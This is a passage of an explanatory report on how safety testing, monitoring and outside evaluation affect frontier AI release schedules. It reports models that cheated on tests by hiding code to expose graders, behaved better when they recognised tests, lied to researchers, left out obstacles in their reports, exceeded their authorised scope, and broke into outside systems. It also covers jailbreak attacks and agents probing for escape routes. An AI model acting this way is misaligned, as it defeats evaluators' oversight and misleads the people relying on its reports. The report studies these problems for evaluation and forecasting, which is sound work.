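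| Does it stay within its authorised scope? | Very hard tasks with a forbidden shortcut nearby | Yes, but the final model needs testing too |
| Does it deceive users? | Coding tasks and a broken search tool | Yes, with the same limitation |
| Can people misuse it? | Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its refusals | Only partly, since the final safeguards may not exist yet |

The first check can block a model's release, and passing it depends on OpenAI's own judgment of the risk rather than a set number of days. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews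 one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then recommends whether to deploy the model, but the company's leadership can reject its advice.

Other developers have similar procedures. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) describes internal councils at Google DeepMind that review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early policies from three developers. These policies typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment. The companies wrote the policies themselves, but new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This may make it harder for a developer to shorten its own review.

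Some tests take work to prepare. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data contained some of the answers, so it assembled another 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. A developer can prepare such a test before training ends, but not years ahead, because the flaws must be newer than the training data.

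### Starting before training ends

Early tests of dangerous capabilities are more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. If a checkpoint can already carry out a dangerous attack, the final model probably can too, but a model that can't may still learn to do so in the remaining training. Beam's score on DeepSWE, for example, was still rising in the last days of its RL run.

On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September, two days before release. The early warning gave the company more than three weeks to strengthen its safeguards before it reached a final judgement.

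The developer can also watch for bad behaviour during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company counts its monitors' warnings from one RL step to the next and uses the results to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Finding a problem during training may let the developer fix it by changing the rest of the run instead of starting another.

Monitoring can slow the run, though. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it takes about 20% as much computing as the monitored model uses to generate its answers and actions. At that rate, a 28-day RL run would take about 34 days if it were limited by how fast its chips could produce rollouts and the monitors had to share those chips. The delay would be smaller if the developer had spare chips or if the rollouts spent much of their time waiting for tools.

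If all the tests together take 20 days and the developer can complete 12 days' worth on checkpoints during training, they add only eight days after training. Late changes to the model reduce the time saved. Clean test results for Beam's two branches, for example, could not guarantee that the merged model would behave the same way.

### How many trials are enough

The length of the remaining tests depends on how sure the developer wants to be. If a model fails a share $p$ of its tasks and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is

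$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A developer that sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. The largest failure rate that it can't rule out is therefore

$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasts eight hours, they take 24,000 hours in total, or one day if 1,000 run at a time. The next table also shows the times with 110,000 running at once, the number of rollouts Reflection ran in parallel during Beam's RL.

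| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time with 1,000 at once | Time with 110,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 day | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 days | 9 days |

The test takes at least eight hours, however many machines the developer has. Beyond that, the time depends on the target failure rate, and the right target depends on how people will use the model. If customers gave a model a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 failures a day. That many may be tolerable if the model writes clumsy code, but not if it deletes company records.

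A model also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the target rate, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. The developer could instead allow one failure, but would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

The 3/n rule also requires the trials to be independent. Running 30 tasks 100 times each produces 3,000 results. But if the same tasks always cause the failures, the developer effectively has 30 trials and can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

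#### Looking for rare failures

Random trials are inefficient at finding rare failures, so OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds, and then adjusts its own next attempt. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

A failure might occur in 1 of 10,000 ordinary tasks but in 1 of 10 tasks under conditions that an auditor creates. Thirty trials under those conditions would have about a 96% chance of revealing it, whereas ordinary testing would need about 30,000 trials for a similar chance. But an audit that finds nothing doesn't yield a failure rate, because nobody knows which conditions the auditor missed. Audits can therefore supplement random trials but not replace them.

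OpenAI can also start a trial partway through a task by having the new model continue from a record of an earlier session, while a second model simulates the tools' responses. A developer that expects problems in the final hour of an eight-hour task could test just that hour. But the new model might never have reached that situation by itself, so the developer still needs some full-length trials.

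### Fixing a failure and testing again

When a model fails a test, the developer usually trains it further or adds a safeguard, then tests it again. Earlier results don't fully apply to the repaired model, because the repair may change behavior unrelated to the fault. Repairs can also make a model less useful. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Training it to refuse more harmful requests could make it refuse more harmless ones too, so Reflection would have to measure both rates again.

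The developer needs to run new tests as well as repeat the old ones. If it trains the model on the tasks the model failed and then repeats those tasks, a clean result may show only that the model learned the answers. For Astra, OpenAI retested the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds and used its newest automated attackers to look for others. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

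The repairs can easily take longer than the tests. Suppose that a round of 3,000 trials takes a day, each repair takes four days and the model fails three times before it passes. The four rounds and three repairs take 16 days. Having enough machines to run all 3,000 trials at once would cut each round to eight hours and save less than three days in total, while halving the repair time would save six days.

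A developer can also try to find more faults per round. With a failure rate of 1 in 300, the first 1,000 trials have about a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. Starting the repair then would save 16 hours, but the full 3,000 trials would produce about ten failures on average. If several faults caused these failures, the developer may be able to repair them together and avoid another round.

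### When the model recognises a test

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A model that notices it is being tested may be more careful than usual, which would make a clean result weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Let $r$ be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test and therefore behaves well. Only the other trials can reveal how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the bound becomes

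$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 trials without a failure count as only 300, and the developer can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would take 30,000 such trials. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The developer also has to guess what share of the tests the model recognises, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

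GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The company therefore has to keep making its tests more realistic, though it can do some of this work while the next model trains.

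A model that recognizes a test doesn't always look safer than it is. OpenAI studied models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone is testing or grading them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But a ranking doesn't show how often any model fails, and the 3/n rule is meant to put an upper limit on that rate.

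Monitoring the model's use inside the company avoids some of the artificiality of tests, but it can take much longer. If staff give the model 10,000 tasks a day, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 30 days without a failure. If the monitors catch only half of all failures, it takes 60 days. More chips would shorten this only if staff had more work for the model. OpenAI cautions that its researchers use models differently from other people, so some failures might appear only after release.

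### The delays of 2026

OpenAI's delays in the second half of 2026 included planned testing, unplanned pauses and a cancelled release. Of these, only planned testing belongs in a schedule from the start.

| Date | What OpenAI delayed | Kind of delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August to 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra, during further tests and work on safeguards | Planned testing, with unplanned additions | At most 27 days |
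| Announced 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Unplanned pause | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Unplanned pause | More than two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | RL and internal use of its frontier models | Unplanned pause | 11 days |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled release | About seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra |

The first pause followed a security incident in July in which OpenAI's agents gained access to another company's systems. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that it also moved resources towards safety. The finding that Astra might be Critical led to further restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal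 work that did not meet its stricter security rules.

These delays overlapped, so adding them together would overstate their effect. The largest RL run was for a later version of Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run. The hold therefore delayed the later version more than it delayed GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

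The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found several previously unknown weaknesses. The company repaired these and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. An outsider who assumed training restarted that day would have counted a pause of 33 days instead of 11.

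Anthropic also interrupted its work, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August.

#### The cancelled model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work.

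GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If it replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. The September pause might account for some of that delay. The delay from a cancelled release also depends on whether the developer can repair the model with more RL or has to replace its base model.

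In the system card, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had cited a similar problem as one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or OpenAI may have accepted the weakness for the sake of other improvements. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that a model must pass every test before release.

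### Could developers avoid this time?

Better preparation would probably have prevented much of the delay. OpenAI paused both times mainly to repair its research systems. Before the first pause, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, and the September incident involved a configuration error. If it had built stronger isolation and monitoring earlier, while other models were training, it might not have had to stop. It can also use the new systems for later models, so the next one need not take as long.

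OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening its systems when the September incident happened. More capable models can find weaknesses that earlier ones missed, so developers have to repeat some of this work as models improve. OpenAI acknowledges that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it has an interest in presenting its pauses as responsible.

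In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accused the company of putting rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state cites 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control. These are allegations, but they suggest that skipping tests can also cause delays later if a court or regulator steps in.

The case for counting testing time as part of the build is strongest for GPT-6.1, because its main expected improvement was handling tasks without human help. A model that exceeds its authority or misreports its work needs more supervision, so it falls short on that improvement. GPT-6.1 might have qualified as a successor in September if the developer defines one only by coding scores, but if the definition includes eight hours of reliable work without supervision, passing these tests is part of building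 the model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Wall Street Journal's report, argues that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim because it doubts that developers can yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Writing a safety case would add planned work to each run, but a developer could do much of it beforehand, and it might prevent a longer pause halfway through.

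A forecast can account for possible pauses and cancellations by weighting each delay by its probability. Suppose that planned tests take 14 days, and that the developer has a 50% chance of a 12-day pause and, independently, a 20% chance of a cancelled release that adds 50 days. The average is 14 + 6 + 10 = 30 days, but there is a 40% chance that neither delay happens and the tests take only 14 days.

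## Independent validation by outside evaluators

A developer can also have outsiders test its model before release. METR, Apollo Research, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and security firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan do much of this work. Documented testing periods range from less than a week to four months, but a developer can run its own tests during most of that time. In many places, it can also release a model without any outside testing.

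Outside evaluators often know fields such as biology or hacking better than the developer's staff and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They can use private tests, which are less likely to have been in the model's training data. Their findings may also persuade people who wouldn't take the developer's word. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust and protection against blind spots among its reasons for inviting them. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from their results about settings other than the one tested. The developer's own results have the same weakness.

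### From the contract to the report

An evaluation starts with an agreement on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gave each token, and lets evaluators train a version on their own data. White-box access lets them see all the model's internal calculations. Deeper access needs more precautions, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure rooms, which the developer's staff have to find time to arrange.

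Negotiating a new kind of agreement with outside evaluators can take months. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic announced 33 days later, on 15 October, that six METR staff were embedded there, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on the same day as Amodei, and his company signed its first agreements 65 days later, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. As late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports, according to unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, though Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. Evaluators who already have a contract can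 skip most of this negotiation for the next model.

The evaluators then connect the model to the software that lets it run commands and use tools. They usually want a version with few safeguards, because refusals can hide the model's abilities. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

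Evaluators next try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task because the prompt was unclear or the tools didn't suit it, so they try different prompts, tools and time limits. The public hasn't used the new model yet, so evaluators can't rely on techniques that other users have found. Short deadlines make elicitation much harder. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build special software for the model or repeat runs that went wrong. They can still find obvious dangers, but if they find none, the reason may be that the model needed better tools.

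Deeper access to a model can save evaluators time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving a particular one-word answer. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 1,000 of them to estimate that chance to within three percentage points, while one who can see the model's probabilities can get it from a single calculation. Seeing the probabilities doesn't help in this way with an eight-hour task, because the model's chance of finishing depends on thousands of choices and on what its tools return.

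As with the developer's own tests, the runs take at least as long as the longest task. Someone then has to work out what happened in them, which can be hard to rush. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, for example, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident. They at first had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or were confidently wrong. AI can shorten this step only if the people overseeing the analysis can trust its work or check it quickly.

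Finally, the developer usually reviews the report for trade secrets before the evaluators publish it. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. Publication doesn't have to delay a release, because the developer can act on the findings as soon as it hears them.

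### How much time evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. That year Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and gave Apollo Research and AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they follow EU law, suggests considerably more time, "at least 20 business days" (about four weeks) for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues describe this as a requirement, but the Code gives it only as an example of adequate time.

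The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 take even longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, another research group, is to spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, according to thezvi, with a follow-up planned for early 2027.

| Outside work | Time allowed |
|---|---|
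| Apollo Research and AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI | 6 days on site, in three visits |
| Gray Swan's public contest, with Beam among the targets | 3 weeks |
| Example in the EU Code | At least 20 business days |
| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | 6 weeks, then about 8 more |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | 4 months |

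Only the Claude and EU rows refer to testing a particular model before release. Apollo Research will look at training, tests and internal use in general, so its four months should not count toward the schedule of OpenAI's next model. Many reports, including METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol, omit the evaluators' time.

A four-week outside evaluation may add much less than four weeks to the schedule. If the developer's own tests of the finished model take 14 days and the outside evaluators need 28, the outside evaluation adds 14 days when both start on the same day. If the outside evaluators start two weeks before training ends, they add no time, provided the model doesn't change much in those two weeks.

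### Timing people on long tasks

METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs. The probability that the model succeeds at a task follows an S-shaped curve,

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the person's time, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

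To fit this curve, METR has to know how long each task takes people. In January 2026 its test suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. If people needed twice as long as estimated for every task near the model's limit, the true horizon would be about twice the reported one.

Timing three people on each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 78 working days of expert labour. Once METR had recruited enough experts, it could finish in a few days. It could do this before the new model existed and reuse the times for later models. The delay becomes a problem when the existing tasks are too easy for a model and the test needs longer ones. Timing people on month-long projects takes a month, however many people METR hires.

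### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the limits of METR's tasks by June 2026. METR also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

The measured horizon depended on how METR counted these runs.

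| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

A made-up example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Counting cheating as failure gives a 40% success rate and a horizon below 16 hours. Counting it as success gives 70% and a horizon well above 16 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives four successes in seven, or 57%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

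METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the outside judgement depended partly on the developer's own evidence. Running the same tasks for another month would probably have narrowed the intervals without showing which rule was right. METR needed longer tasks that are harder to cheat on. It also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so more time to rewrite and repeat tasks might have helped.

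METR was more worried about later models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a future model misbehaves less, it may have improved or it may have learned to hide its behaviour, and METR says evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test. Apollo Research found an early hint of this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It may have noticed the tests less often, or just mentioned them less.

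### When the model changes

Results can also go out of date before the report appears. On one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint finished six of ten in May. A developer that used the April result to judge the May checkpoint could have badly underestimated it.

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was really better. If both checkpoints had the same ability, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint. The extra runs would cost money but needn't take longer.

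Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the released version differs from the one the evaluators tested. This makes it hard to save time by starting the evaluation early. One compromise is to do the slow work of setup and elicitation on an early checkpoint, then repeat the most important tests on the final one. If the repeat tests take three days, outside evaluation adds at most three days after training, unless it finds a new problem. The developer would also have to avoid changing the model after the repeat tests, which may be difficult if its staff are still fixing faults.

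### Beam's outside tests

Several outside groups tested Beam, much of it while Reflection was still developing the model. Testers from two contractors, Handshake and Mercor, spent 1,000 and 500 person-hours respectively trying to make it misbehave, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Ten people working full time would need just under four weeks to complete those 1,500 hours, and fifty would need less than one. Reflection fed failures from earlier rounds back into training, so only the tests of the final checkpoint had to wait for training to end.

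Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker called Shade, which made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Most attempts failed, but Shade eventually succeeded in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios and in most of the others. Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 87% in 200. An evaluator who made only ten attempts to save time would have judged Beam much safer than it was.

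Gray Swan's tests of cheating were much smaller. Beam never left its authorised scope in five runs of a hacking exercise that it could solve within the rules, but five runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 45%. When Beam could finish the exercise only by breaking the rules, it broke them in four of five runs.

Irregular tested Beam's hacking skills on private challenges. Beam solved between 43% and 60% of the individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the longer scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" didn't materially change the threat from cyberattacks. That qualification matters because others can train an open-weight model further. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider it especially valuable for evaluators to retrain open models as an attacker might.

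Reflection gives no dates for the work by Gray Swan's attacker or Irregular. The three-week public contest probably didn't delay the release, since Reflection's November report describes Beam as still in the contest after the weights came out.

### Which arrangements can delay a release

For a forecast, whether the developer has to wait for outside evaluators matters more than how much time the evaluators would like. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether to wait.

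Embedded evaluators have more access than ordinary testers but not necessarily more power. According to Clubic, METR's team at Anthropic has company equipment and nearly the same access as the staff who assess risk, though not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories but can't veto METR's publications. The threat of public criticism might make Anthropic hesitate over a bad decision, but the right to publish doesn't let METR stop a release.

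OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" Altman had promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to thezvi, and none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also choose which staff Apollo Research may speak to.

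Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait for a successor model, because a team that already knows the company's systems can start during training and doesn't have to negotiate access again. But working so closely with a company can make them less independent. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, will pay for its work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

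Government rules vary just as much in their power to delay a release.

| Arrangement | Position in December 2026 | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies signed it in September | Only if a company chooses to wait |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Yes, if the required work isn't finished |

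The accord commits the companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. An audit law such as Illinois's lengthens the schedule only if a developer must wait for the audit before releasing a model. A periodic audit of the developer's procedures could take months without delaying any particular model.

The EU has the most control over the release date. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must submit a safety report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The EU's AI Act, which underlies the Code, lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

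The Code also requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. One covers models no more dangerous than an earlier model already judged safe. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. A successor will often not qualify, at least for risks related to the skills that improved. For example, a better coding model might need new outside tests for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

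The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. A company that started this search only after finishing its model, and then gave the evaluator another 20 business days, would wait eight weeks. If a company searched during training and found nobody, it could skip the outside evaluation, but it would have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable.

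## Adding the stages together and checking against release dates

The total time depends on how long each stage takes and which stages have to wait for others. The schedule below uses round numbers for illustration and doesn't describe any particular developer.

$$\text{experiments (8 weeks)} \rightarrow \text{pretraining (12)} \rightarrow \text{RL (4)} \rightarrow \text{final tests (3)}$$

Each arrow means that the next stage can't start until the previous one finishes, so the build takes 27 weeks. If better tools and faster chips make experiments and pretraining ten times faster, those stages take 0.8 and 1.2 weeks, and the total falls to 9 weeks. The whole build is only three times faster because RL and tests still take 7 weeks, as Amdahl's law predicts.

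A real project also includes work that runs beside this chain. The next table adds two such jobs, again with invented lengths.

| Stage | Length in weeks | Has to wait for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 8 | Nothing | Week 8 |
| Pretraining | 12 | Experiments | Week 20 |
| Building RL tasks and graders | 10 | Nothing | Week 10 |
| RL | 4 | Pretraining, RL tasks | Week 24 |
| Preparing tests and contracts with evaluators | 6 | Nothing | Week 6 |
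| Final tests | 3 | RL, test preparation | Week 27 |

A stage's earliest finish is the latest finish among the stages it depends on, plus its own length. The RL tasks are ready ten weeks before RL can start, so building them could take up to ten weeks longer without delaying the build. The tenfold speedup removes this slack. Pretraining would end in week 2, but RL couldn't start until its tasks were ready in week 10. The build would then take 17 weeks, instead of the 9 it would take if RL could start right after pretraining.

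### The same schedule on each route

The total also depends on which of the three routes the developer takes to a successor. For the slowest route, the table uses the 26-month wait from the earlier example of a new site with gas turbines.

| Route | What remains to be done | Length |
|---|---|---|
| More post-training on an existing base | RL and tests | 7 weeks |
| New base model on existing chips | All four stages | 27 weeks |
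| Larger base model in a new data centre | Construction, pretraining, RL and tests | About 132 weeks |

The 7-week figure applies only if the developer already has new tasks to train on. If it still has to build them, the quickest route takes 17 weeks.

On the slowest route, the experiments add no time because the developer can finish them while builders work on the site. Making pretraining ten times faster would save less than 11 of the 132 weeks. Getting power three months earlier would save more, if power were the last thing the site needed.

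Beam's measured stages fit the middle route. Replacing that route's 12 weeks of pretraining and midtraining with Beam's 26 days gives a total of about 19 weeks.

### Which stages can overlap

The team has to settle the architecture before pretraining starts, but it can test RL methods on an older model during the main run. If 3 of the 8 weeks of experiments can overlap with pretraining in this way, the build shrinks to 24 weeks. Running some of the final tests on a checkpoint during RL might save another week.

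The saving disappears if both jobs run on the same chips. If the RL experiments take a fifth of the cluster throughout pretraining, the main run has only 80% of the chips and takes 15 weeks instead of 12, which cancels the three weeks gained.

A developer can also start pretraining before the last results on the recipe arrive. If it starts three weeks early and the results confirm the recipe, it saves three weeks. If they don't, it has to start again and has wasted three weeks of computing, but it finishes no later than if it had waited. Starting early therefore suits a developer that is shorter of time than of chips.

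### Carrying ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster rarely knows exactly how long a stage will take, so each stage needs a range. The simplest way to get a range for the total is to add the low ends together and the high ends together, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because all four stages are unlikely to go unusually well, or unusually badly, in the same project.

Random sampling gives a better range. A computer draws a duration for each stage, adds them up and repeats this thousands of times. Where parallel branches of work meet, it uses the later finish time. The forecaster then reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the totals. Epoch AI used this method to estimate when training runs might stop getting longer.

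| Stage | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 8 weeks | 4 to 16 |
| Pretraining | 12 weeks | 8 to 18 |
| RL | 4 weeks | 2 to 8 |
| Final tests | 3 weeks | 1.5 to 6 |
| Total from adding the ends | 27 weeks | 15.5 to 48 |
| Total if the stages vary independently | 28 weeks | 21 to 39 |

The last row assumes that the length of each stage follows a log-normal distribution, which makes doubling as likely as halving. The middle estimate rises to 28 weeks because doubling adds more time than halving saves. About half of the variance in the total comes from the experiments, so learning that a company has frozen its recipe would improve this forecast more than learning how long its tests take.

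Stage durations often vary together, because an unreliable cluster slows both pretraining and RL. The true range then lies somewhere between the last two rows. Denain and Wu faced the same problem when they estimated training costs. In each of 50,000 draws, they used one utilisation and one chip price for all of a company's models, because they thought these depended mostly on market conditions. A forecaster can likewise use one value for the cluster's reliability across all stages in each draw.

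Parallel branches add a delay that single-number estimates leave out, because a merger has to wait for the slowest branch. If Beam's two post-training branches had each had an even chance of finishing within four weeks, independently of each other, the chance that both were ready by then would have been only 25%.

### How often the lead changes

Release dates provide a check on such schedules. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

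The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but the lead often passed between models from the same company. A later Epoch AI table lists 13 leading models between September 2024 and June 2026, and in 7 of the 12 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another.

Many of the gains were also tiny, because Epoch counts any rise as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point. The order can reverse when Epoch recalculates the index with new data. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in one edition and 0.8 points behind it in a later one. Epoch says that several of the leads would have lasted longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

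So the seven weeks measure how often some company releases a model that scores at least slightly higher than all others, not how long one developer takes to beat its own best model by a useful margin.

### Several models in progress at once

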